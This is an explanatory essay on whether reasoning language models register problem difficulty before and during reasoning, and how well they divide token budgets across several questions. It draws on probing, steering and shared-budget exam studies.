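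A model can do only so much without writing. If Tomlinson and colleagues' lower bounds on trace length hold for real models, a model whose trace falls far below them skipped part of the work, even if it got the right answer. For most problems nobody knows the minimum length, so the practical test is whether accuracy falls when the model has to answer immediately. If it does, the written steps were helping, even if there were only a few.

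## Does a model know how hard a problem is before it starts?

In many open models, the hidden states contain information about a problem's difficulty after the model reads the problem and before it writes anything. A simple regression on these states predicts how hard people find the problem and, less accurately, whether the model will solve it. It is much less clear that models use this information to decide how long to reason.

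### Reading difficulty from the prompt

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues' probes take the hidden state $h$ at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. A linear probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights $w$ that bring these sums closest to the known difficulty scores $y_i$, with a penalty on large weights:

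$$\min_w \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The language model itself doesn't change. Without the penalty, a probe could memorise the training scores, because it has a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, and Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on only 640 contest problems. They fitted probes at every layer and at several token positions, chose the best one using 160 other problems, and tested it on 2,975 more.

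If a probe predicts difficulty well on new problems, the hidden state contains information about difficulty that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not have combined that information into an estimate. For example, the hidden state might record that a question is about probability, has three conditions and is worded like a contest problem. The probe could add up those facts to predict difficulty even if the model never did.

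### Hard for people or hard for the model?

The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual values on the contest problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues also made predictions from the words in the question and from its length, without using the model's hidden states.

| Target and source | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
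|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from hidden states | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, from length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success rate, from hidden states | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate, from length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

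Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models robustly encode how hard a problem is for humans, but encode their own success rate less robustly. The success rate also becomes harder to read from GPT-OSS-20B as its effort setting rises.

Some of this contrast probably comes from measurement. The human scores are based on large numbers of students, but GPT-OSS-20B's success rates are based on only five attempts per problem, compared with 50 for the Qwen models. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five correct answers out of five, and one that it solves 80% of the time has a 33% chance, so five attempts often can't rank the two. Ranking gets harder as the model improves, because more problems end up near the top of the scale. GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer out of five was correct on 60% of the contest problems at low effort and 84% at high effort. Predictions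 from words alone got worse too, as we'd expect if the target had become noisier.

Another measure, the AUROC, avoids ranking success rates. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. When the probe predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right, its average AUROC on three other sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. About four fifths of that fall comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, only two of which the model got wrong at high effort. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was 0.85 at low effort and 0.86 at high effort, but on the contest problems in the table it fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The decline therefore seems real on some problems but isn't general.

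At every effort setting, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty scores did. This is some evidence that the signal tracks difficulty for this model specifically. A stricter test would predict GPT-OSS-20B's failures from another model's hidden states. If that worked equally well, the original probe might just have learned from its training labels which kinds of question GPT-OSS-20B gets wrong.

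The probes are less reliable on unfamiliar problems. One trained on DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on MATH had an AUROC of 0.52 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, although a probe trained on GSM8K reached only 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K as the one trained on it. Poor transfer could be a limitation of the probe, since a model might have a general estimate of difficulty that a probe trained on one set of problems doesn't isolate.

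### How much of the signal is wording?

The predictions from words use TF-IDF, which weights a word more heavily if it is frequent in that question and rare in the others. A regression on these weights can learn that questions containing "logarithm" tend to be harder than questions containing "apples". The regression has no information about how to solve the questions, but in GPT-OSS-20B's test its predictions of human difficulty had a correlation of 0.74 with the true scores, compared with 0.83 or 0.84 for predictions from the hidden states.

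Squaring the correlations suggests that words account for roughly 55% of the variation and hidden states for roughly 70%. So wording could explain most of what the probe detects, though not all of it. The probe had no advantage on one task, predicting which programming problems DeepSeek-R1-7B would solve within five tries. The AUROC was 0.81 using hidden states and 0.83 using words.

TF-IDF also ignores other superficial features, such as word order and phrasing, so not all of the gap between 0.74 and 0.84 is evidence of deeper understanding. A stronger test would use problems with nearly the same wording but very different difficulty. For example, finding the last digit of 7² is trivial, while finding the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ requires noticing that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in a cycle. A probe that had learned only about topics and vocabulary would rate these problems about equally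 hard.

### Does length follow human difficulty?

Lugoloobi and colleagues also argue that the length of GPT-OSS-20B's output reflects how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. They grouped its responses by length and found that the longer groups came from problems that people find harder, especially at higher effort settings. But the longer groups also had lower success rates, as we would expect if length reflected the model's own chance of failure.

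To separate the two, we need partial correlations, which estimate how closely two quantities go together when a third is held fixed. With $L$ for length, $H$ for human difficulty and $M$ for the model's failure rate, the correlation between length and failure rate with human difficulty held fixed is:

$$r_{LM \cdot H} = \frac{r_{LM} - r_{LH}\,r_{HM}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LH}^2)(1 - r_{HM}^2)}}$$

For the claim to hold, the partial correlation between length and failure rate, with human difficulty held fixed, should be close to zero, while the one between length and human difficulty, with failure rate held fixed, should be clearly positive. Suppose length correlates with human difficulty at 0.6, and human difficulty correlates with failure rate at 0.5. If length and failure rate correlate at 0.3, their partial correlation is zero, because human difficulty accounts for the whole link. If they correlate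 at 0.5, it is about 0.29, and how hard the problem is for the model matters too. Lugoloobi and colleagues plot the trends separately, so their plots don't show which case applies.

Even this test would be biased, because a failure rate estimated from five attempts is imprecise. Holding the estimate fixed removes only part of the true rate's influence, and some of the rest would look like an effect of human difficulty. A cleaner comparison would use only problems that the model solves on all of, say, 50 attempts. If the model still wrote more on the problems people find harder, its failure rate would be an unlikely explanation. The GPT-OSS models showed this pattern on arithmetic, but the harder sums take more steps, so the comparison would also have to hold the number of steps fixed.

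### Pushing a model toward "easier"

To find out whether the signal affects anything, researchers add a multiple of a difficulty direction $r$ to the hidden state while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

A negative $\lambda$ makes the hidden state look more like that of an easy problem.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained difficulty probes on 60 models and tried pushing one of them toward "easier" or "harder". That model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a small mathematics model that isn't trained to write long reasoning traces. Pushing it toward "easier" shortened its output and raised its accuracy on MATH500, on problems of every predicted difficulty. Pushing it toward "harder" lengthened its output and mostly lowered accuracy.

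But the shorter output may not mean less deliberation. In Lugoloobi and Russell's example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached its token limit. When steered toward "easier", it wrote a short solution with some Python code and got the right answer. Avoiding such loops would make responses shorter and more accurate even if the direction had nothing to do with difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell attribute the gain to less of this kind of output, and caution that the effect may be specific to the model.

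The evidence from reasoning models is better. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the length of the trace from the hidden state when reasoning begins. Predicted and actual lengths correlated at over 0.8 in several models. They then computed a direction from easier to harder problems by subtracting the average hidden state for the easiest level of MATH problems from the averages for harder levels. Pushing the hidden states of three reasoning models toward the easier end steadily shortened their traces without changing the length of the final answers, and generally lowered accuracy. Small pushes toward the harder end raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points across five models.

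This is close to what we'd expect if the models used an estimate of difficulty to allocate effort. It also seems to contradict an experiment by Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, in which pushing DeepSeek-R1-7B along a difficulty direction barely changed the length of its reasoning, whereas Sheng and colleagues found an effect in the same model. One likely reason is that Gjølbye and colleagues removed everything related to trace length from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores before they looked for the direction, so they were pushing on the part of difficulty unrelated to length. They also tested programming problems, while Sheng and colleagues tested mathematics.

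Sheng and colleagues' direction has the opposite weakness. Hard problems differ from easy ones in topic, wording and the length of the reasoning they usually get, and subtracting averages captures all these differences. Pushing the model along the direction also changed how likely it was to write the token that ends its reasoning. So the direction could control reasoning length based on familiar features of the question, without any estimate of difficulty.

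Adding the same push to every problem also doesn't show that the direction explains why the model normally writes more on some problems than on others. A test of this could set every problem to the same value along the direction. If the model normally relies on the direction, traces for easy and hard problems should then become more similar in length.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can find accurate information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state both rise with difficulty, but later layers respond only to the first. A probe trained to predict difficulty might put all its weight on the second. Its predictions would be very accurate, but changing the second number would not affect the model's output.

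This appears to happen in practice. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the greatest effect on later computation. These were much better than ordinary probes for steering and almost as good at detecting the concepts, so ordinary probes must have relied partly on directions with little effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering a model along directions related to whether its answer would be correct. None consistently changed how often it succeeded, though the tests were small. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe that detected when errors spread through a model's reasoning was no more useful for steering than a random direction.

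A failed push, such as the one by Gjølbye and colleagues, can't settle whether a model uses difficulty. In the example with two numbers, changing the second number has no effect, but the model still uses difficulty through the first.

### Estimates that change during reasoning

A problem can seem easier or harder once work on it has begun. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the current difficulty after every step on the hardest MATH-500 problems. A rating of 1 meant the problem was almost solved, 2 that some uncertainty remained, and 3 that a key insight was missing. For all four models, the average rating fell as the reasoning went on.

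They also trained a probe to estimate difficulty from the hidden state at the end of each step. As their measure of difficulty they used the number of tokens left before the reasoning ends:

$$r_s = t_{\text{end}} - t_s$$

Here $t_s$ is the position where step $s$ ends. After a log transform and rescaling, the probe accounted for about 80% of the variation in one Qwen3 model.

This target measures how close the model is to stopping, which isn't the same as difficulty. A model that is 100 tokens from the end of a 1,000-token trace gets the same score as one 100 tokens from the end of a 10,000-token trace, although the second problem may be much harder. The number of remaining tokens also always falls as a trace proceeds, so the probe could do well by detecting signs of progress, such as an answer the model has already found. The rating scale is also partly about progress.

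An estimate of remaining work could still help allocate deliberation. Tu and colleagues used theirs to discourage words like "wait" on steps that seemed easy, which saved tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. Discouraging those words by a constant amount reduced accuracy substantially. The hidden states therefore contain information that could guide when to stop, but because the control came from outside the model, the result doesn't show that the model already uses that information for this purpose.

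### The problem or the attempt?

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that many probes that seem to predict whether an attempt will succeed are mostly reading how hard the problem is. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard one and gets one right. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. There are 100 ways to pair a success with a failure:

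| Pair | Number | Which gets the higher score? |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy, failure on hard | 81 | The success |
| Success and failure on the same problem | 18 | Neither |
| Success on hard, failure on easy | 1 | The failure |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Yet the predictor can't tell a good attempt at either problem from a bad one.

Bulut found much the same in real data. For 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 attempts, he predicted whether each one succeeded from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the trace. Published AUROCs for probes that read hidden states during reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95.

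He then rebuilt one such probe, which reads DeepSeek-R1-7B's hidden state after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem. The test used 22 problems with 256 attempts each, so the result isn't just due to too few attempts. On three problems that the model rarely failed, however, a probe fitted to each problem alone could pick out the failures early. On two of them, the failed attempts were unusually short, apparently because the model answered without much reasoning.

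This is a serious objection to most uses of these probes. But it tends to support the idea that a model registers difficulty in advance, since an advance estimate should contain information about the problem. Such a probe still can't be cited as evidence that the model monitors how its current attempt is going.

Bulut also found that the signal fades quickly. By 32 tokens into the reasoning, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of only about 0.55 across problems. The information may still be available to guide the thousands of tokens that can follow, even after it has faded from the newest token, because a language model can attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens, including those of the prompt.

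### Asking the model directly

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher estimates on average for tasks they went on to solve than for tasks they failed. A model can be overconfident and still rank tasks correctly. If it solves half of them, and estimates 90% for each of those and 70% for each of the rest, its average estimate is 80%, far above its success rate, but it ranks every task it solves above every task it fails.

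Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for these tasks, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chance of success. Their results therefore cover estimates made before the work, but not reasoning models in normal use. In another experiment, models with and without reasoning tried to fix real software issues and updated their estimates after every action. The reasoning models were no better at predicting success than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step.

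Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. But the estimates did respond to difficulty. On a harder benchmark, every model's estimate fell, by only two or three percentage points less than its success rate did.

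Predicting effort seems to be harder. Bai, Huang and colleagues asked eight coding agents how many tokens they would use on each of 500 software issues. The agents could inspect the project before answering, and some of the older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task. Even so, the best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and all the agents tended to underestimate.

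That is far below the correlation of over 0.8 that Sheng and colleagues got by reading hidden states, but the two tasks are too different for this gap to show that models have information about their future effort that they can't report. The length of a mathematics trace depends mainly on the question, while an agent's token use also depends on which files it opens and what its tests show. Bai and colleagues note that token use varies widely even between runs on the same issue, and no advance estimate could predict that variation. A fair comparison would ask a reasoning model to predict the length of its own trace on the same mathematics problems, and train a probe to predict it from the hidden states at the same moment.

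## Can a model decide which problems deserve more thought?

A model that could estimate difficulty perfectly would still have to decide how much effort each problem deserves. When reasoning models have to share one token budget among several questions, they mostly work in the order given, and many questions get no attention. Asking the models to plan first doesn't solve this, because their plans give most questions too few tokens.

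### What another thousand tokens are worth

In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each piece of thinking as a choice that uses resources and may bring a benefit. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their central quantity, the value of computation, to language models. This value is the expected gain from more thought minus the resources it uses, the same calculation Wang used to explain why people give up on puzzles. The gain is zero unless the extra thought could change the answer.

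Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer to a 10-point question is 12 and a 40% chance that it is 15. Answering 12 now would earn 6 points on average. A check that revealed the correct answer would raise this to 10, so it is worth up to 4 points. A weaker check that moved the model's confidence in 12 to either 70% or 55% would be worth nothing, because the model would answer 12 either way.

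When exam questions share a token budget, using a token on one question means giving up the points it could have earned on another. In the next example, an easy question and a hard one share 4,000 tokens, and neither benefits from more than 4,000.

| Tokens spent on a question | Chance of solving the easy one | Chance of solving the hard one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 15% |
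| 3,000 | 85% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 88% | 40% |

The next table gives the expected score for each way of dividing the budget.

| Easy question | Hard question | Both worth 10 points | Hard one worth 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | **9.0** | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.0 | **13.0** |
| 0 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

When the easy and hard questions are worth equal points, the hard one should get only a quarter of the token budget. If the hard one is worth 30 points, it should get three quarters. The best split also depends on the size of the budget, and with 7,000 tokens and equal points, it is 3,000 for the easy question and 4,000 for the hard one.

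The solver also has to consider more than the next thousand tokens. When the hard question is worth 30 points, the first thousand tokens spent on it add only 1.5 points, while the first and second thousand spent on the easy question add 4 and 3. A solver that always chose the largest immediate gain would spend its first two thousand tokens on the easy question, and could then score at most 11.5 points instead of 13.

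*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three Qwen3 models. Accuracy varied with reasoning length mainly on questions that a model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and hardly at all on easier or harder ones. This is partly a result of grouping questions by how often the model solved them, since accuracy can't vary much on a question that it nearly always solves. The researchers also compared attempts that happened to differ in length, so their results don't show how extra tokens would have affected accuracy.

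### Exams with one token budget

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The models were two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Each model saw all the questions, their point values and the total budget, and could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. It wrote one reasoning trace for the whole exam and then gave its answers, which did not count toward the budget.

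The researchers built 50 exams of each length and reused them with different question orders (random, easiest first or hardest first) and different point values. The points were equal (10 per question), random, higher for harder questions or higher for easier ones. The table shows average rank correlations across the seven models.

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
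| Tokens on a question and its position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens on a question and its difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens on a question and its points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Order of work and order on the page | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |

The correlations of token count with question position and with difficulty are partial correlations, each holding the other factor fixed. Later questions got fewer tokens, and this tendency was stronger in longer exams.

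Fan and colleagues counted a question as worked on if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or turned to it at least twice in its trace. The five smaller models worked on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams, so doubling the number of questions hardly changed how many it worked on.

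Working in order does no harm if all the questions offer the same number of points per token. To test whether they did, the researchers had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the question's points by the tokens used. Questions the model got wrong scored zero. On the 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions a model worked on overlapped by 59% with those that offered it the most points per token, the same as chance. They overlapped by 76% with the questions at the top of the page.

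About a third of the tokens in those exams went to questions that the model had failed when it tried them separately. This figure somewhat overstates the waste, because each model had only one separate attempt at each question, and a question it solves half the time would seem unsolvable in half of such tests.

A simple alternative to the shared exam is to put each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the budget. Compared with separate prompts, scores on the shared exam were 2.6 percentage points higher with 5 questions but 5.0 points lower with 20, and all seven models scored lower in the 20-question case. Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with each other, so bad allocation may not fully explain the lower scores.

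### Do the points matter?

Fan and colleagues' results show a clear response to point values in one comparison, although they describe the models as insensitive to value and the correlations are close to zero when points are random. In that comparison, the hardest questions came first, and the researchers changed only the points, from 10 for every question to more for the easier ones. A sensible solver should then start further down the page. The table shows how closely the five smaller models followed the order on the page.

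| Model | Every question worth 10 points | Easier questions worth more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | −0.25 |

All five models moved in the right direction, and Qwen3-32B tended to work from the bottom of the page up. Points that rise steadily down the page may be easier for the models to use than points scattered at random. So stakes can affect which question a model starts with, even though they have little effect on how many tokens it spends on it.

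The two DeepSeek-V4 models did worse on this version. The order in which they worked through the questions still correlated at about 0.6 with the order on the page, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. They are the strongest models in the study, but their skill at solving problems did not make them good at choosing which ones to work on.

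An experiment with code tests more directly whether models respond to points, because it requires little judgment of difficulty. Four of the models predicted what short Python functions return, with a total budget of 3,000 tokens for 10 or 20 questions. A typical question took about 1,000 tokens alone, so the budget covered about three. If 20 questions have random values from 1 to 15, the first three are worth about 24 points on average and the three most valuable about 42. A model could identify the most valuable questions just by reading their point values. Yet the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its points averaged 0.02, and the models worked through the questions almost exactly in the order listed (0.99).

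Telling the models to plan their token use helped them cover more of the mathematics exams. For the five smaller models, coverage of the 20-question exams rose from 40% to 54%. But the link between tokens and points fell from +0.16 to +0.08, so they spread their effort more evenly without directing more of it to questions worth more points. A hint that they could skip questions raised coverage by at most about half as much, and a hint to recheck answers didn't help. Planning barely changed coverage on the code exams, where the token budget was too small to spread across the questions.

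### Reacting to difficulty or planning for it

Models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this correlation weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects effort "reactively, not prospectively". On this account, a model starts a question and keeps working if it proves hard, which it has room to do only on short exams. The researchers argue that if models decided in advance which questions deserved more work, the correlation would have stayed stable or strengthened under pressure.

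But in the worked example, when the budget shrinks from 7,000 tokens to 4,000, the best plan cuts the hard question's share from 57% to 25%. A model that planned perfectly would therefore also show a weaker, possibly even negative, correlation between effort and difficulty on a tighter budget, so we can't tell from the fall from +0.33 to +0.11 whether a model is planning or reacting.

Some of the fall probably comes from questions that the models never reached. On average, about 20% of questions got no tokens in the shortest exams and 55% in the longest. An unreached question gets zero tokens whether it is easy or hard, which weakens the correlation. The extra zeros alone would lower the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.2 if, among the questions a model reached, effort followed difficulty as closely in the longest exams as in the shortest, and token counts had a standard deviation of half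 their mean. This estimate also assumes that reaching a question has nothing to do with its difficulty. Calculating the correlation only for questions that a model worked on would remove most of this effect.

The token counts are also approximate. The researchers searched each trace for labels such as "Q3" and assigned all the text up to the next label to that question. If a model finished question 3 and wrote "now the triangle problem", its work on the triangle would count towards question 3, and the triangle question might seem untouched. Models that labelled early questions more carefully than later ones would appear to neglect the later ones. Fan and colleagues consider the labels reliable in most traces. To guard against brief mentions, they also left questions that barely came up out of the order of work, which hardly changed the result.

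Other results support their interpretation better than the falling correlation does. A model that had judged the questions beforehand and used that judgement should not have used a third of its tokens on questions it couldn't solve alone. Such a model also should not have lost as many points as DeepSeek-V4 did when hard, low-value questions came first. But the models' hidden states might still have contained an estimate of difficulty before the work began, as in other open models, without that estimate affecting what the models did next.

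### Asking for the plan first

In these exams, a model has to allocate its budget while solving the problems. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) separated the two tasks in *TRIAGE*. They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on sets of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other expert subjects. They first had each model attempt every problem once and recorded its successes and token counts. They then gave the model a set of problems with a budget of half the tokens it had used on them, and asked it to list the ones it would attempt, in order, with a token allocation for each.

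The researchers scored the plans against the recorded attempts:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\text{plan}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

$V_{\text{plan}}$ is the number of problems the plan would solve, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for a random order, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the most that any plan could solve. If a random order solves 8 problems, the best plan solves 14, and the model's plan solves 11, then $\eta$ is 0.5.

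Plans averaged 0.10, slightly better than a random order, when each problem used the tokens it had needed before, regardless of its allocation. The average was −0.60 when a problem counted only if its allocation covered that number of tokens. In one set of plans, 80% of the chosen problems got too few tokens, typically about a quarter of what they needed.

The random order didn't depend on guessing how many tokens a problem would take, so a negative score here doesn't mean that the models' allocations were worse than random ones. A fairer comparison keeps each model's chosen problems and order but divides the budget equally among them. Equal division scored −0.13, compared with −0.57 for the models' own allocations of the same budget, so the models would have done better without trying to estimate how many tokens each problem would take.

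The models were less bad at choosing and ordering problems. GLM 5.1 with extended reasoning scored 0.93 on programming problems when its allocations weren't binding, but only 0.32 on the expert questions. In sets containing only problems that a model had already solved, it put the problem needing less computation first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of some ability to predict how much computation a problem will need, but not much.

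Enforcing a model's token allocations may be too strict a test, since a model with fewer tokens could try a shorter method. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked three models to solve problems again within the allocations they had set themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within them 37% of the time, GLM 5.1 16% and Kimi K2.5 6%. All three solved more problems than before, partly because of luck in the new attempts and perhaps partly because of the new instruction. The models usually exceeded their allocations, but sometimes still answered correctly when they did.

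Extended reasoning raised accuracy without consistently improving the plans, but it did help models recognise unanswerable questions. The ten models tested both ways left out 47% of such questions with extended reasoning and 26% without it. *AbstentionBench* had earlier found that reasoning training makes models worse at declining to answer. The results may differ because a planner can leave a question out without having to say that it has no answer. Every problem was worth one point, so the experiment doesn't test whether models plan differently when some problems are worth more than others.

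### Training a model to skip

A model can learn to skip a question to save tokens for others. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on sets of three mathematics problems, with a strict limit of 1,024 tokens for each set. Before each problem, the model had to either skip it or predict whether a solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more.

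The model first learned from examples in which correct solutions were labeled with their actual length and problems it repeatedly failed were labeled "skip". Reinforcement learning then rewarded each correct answer whose length matched the prediction. The table gives the average number of problems solved, out of three, on test papers that put the hardest problem first.

| Version | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
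|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained with cost predictions | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Trained on correct answers alone | 1.19 | 0.68 |

At the token limit used in training, the model did slightly better without predictions of token use. The predictions helped when the limit was tighter than any it had trained on. After training, the model also used fewer tokens on the first problem and more on later ones, and the improvement carried over to test papers with four or five problems.

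Part of the improvement comes from writing shorter correct solutions rather than from better allocation. At 512 tokens, the trained model also solved 1.08 problems instead of 0.55 when the easiest came first, an order in which skipping matters less. In one example, the version without reinforcement learning solved two problems and ran out of tokens on the third, while the full version wrote shorter solutions and solved all three.

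The skipping may also depend on surface cues. Every exam paper had one problem from a school word-problem set, one from a set of contest problems and one from the much harder AIME. The model could learn to skip anything that looked like an AIME problem without estimating its own chance of solving it. Its predictions of length matched the outcome about 90% of the time, but a model can make such a prediction accurate by adjusting how much it writes.

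Zhao and colleagues gave the harder problems more points only when they rescored finished papers, so the model couldn't respond to the points. *e1* (2025) describes training in which the prompt stated how many points a question was worth. After this training, the model wrote more when the prompt stated a higher number. This shows that training can make effort depend on stakes, at least for one question at a time. But the points worked as an effort setting, and the model didn't have to decide whether another question deserved the tokens more.

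### Tests on stronger models

No one seems to have given the strongest models a shared-budget exam yet, but two studies tested how some recent models handle other budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate, as they worked, how much more of a budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. The correlation between skill at the tasks and skill at judging the budget was only about 0.35.

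*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models could save a limited resource for where it would be most useful. In the simplest version, a model saw 60 coloured balls one at a time and could choose up to three colours. It earned a point when it chose a colour and each time that colour appeared again. Three of the eight colours were common, so the best policy was to skip a colour the first time and choose it only if it appeared again.

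In other versions, types of mathematical problem replaced the colours and appeared in the same sequence. To keep a type, the model had to write a program for it. Any program counted in one version, but the program had to work in the last. The table shows how often models chose a colour or type the first time they saw it, which was usually a mistake.

| Model | Coloured balls | Any program counts | Program has to work |
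|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

In the task with coloured balls, Opus wrote that it was too early to commit. When it had to write programs, it started on the first problem immediately and mentioned the budget only when the budget was almost gone. The models could therefore ration a resource when that was the whole task, but mostly stopped doing so when each choice also involved solving a problem. The resource was a number of programs, so the results may not apply to reasoning tokens, but models similarly concentrated on the problem in front of them in the exams.

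Training on the abstract game didn't close this gap. When Wang and Xu trained an older Qwen coding model on the coloured-ball game, its first-sight choices fell from 74% to 6%. The model did equally well when coins in a chest or arrows in a quiver replaced the balls, but it was no better at deciding which programs to write.

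## Where does the adaptation come from, and can it be trained?

Reasoning models write more on harder problems when they get one problem at a time, though they are bad at dividing a shared budget among several problems. They could have learned this from human solutions in their training text, from copying another model's reasoning traces, or from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Developers have also begun to train models directly to write more on harder problems, by making the reward depend on both length and difficulty.

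### Worked solutions in the training text

Human solutions to the contest problems in HARP got longer with difficulty, and so did the responses of chat models that had no training in long reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in models with and without that training on every dataset it covers. Imitation alone can also produce a good match between length and difficulty on familiar problems, as it did in the maze model.

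Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, ran 14 models on six of the tasks from de Varda and colleagues' study and correlated log response length with log human response time. The correlation averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3 (a chat model built on the same base model), and 0.53 for six Qwen and Llama chat models. Much of R1's match with people therefore doesn't seem to need training in long reasoning. But we can't attribute all of that match to human text, because the chat models were trained further after learning from that text.

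### Copying a stronger model's traces

DeepSeek made the other six models in the study by distilling R1, which means training smaller models to reproduce its output. It trained them on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning on them. The distilled models write long traces in R1's style, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, well below R1's and also below that of the chat models. Despite this weaker correlation, they were more accurate than the chat models (90.0% against 85.7%).

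Hu and colleagues argue that distillation passes on the form of long reasoning without the policy behind it. When a student model learns to copy a trace, every token counts equally, so nothing marks which steps led to the answer. They also report a "Linear Inflation Law", in which students produce about 2.44 times their ordinary output regardless of the problem's complexity.

That law can't explain the weaker match, because multiplying every trace's length by the same factor doesn't change a correlation between logarithms. For the correlation to fall, the students must have lengthened some traces more than others within a task. The factor of 2.44 doesn't show these differences because it is calculated from average tokens divided by accuracy.

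Some of the fall in correlation may be noise. The study used one trace per problem and always took the most probable next token, a setting that produced incoherent repetition for Halim and colleagues. If a student sometimes got stuck in a loop, its correlation would drop even if its typical lengths followed human times well. Not all the chat models are the versions the students started from, so it's also uncertain whether distillation destroyed an existing match.

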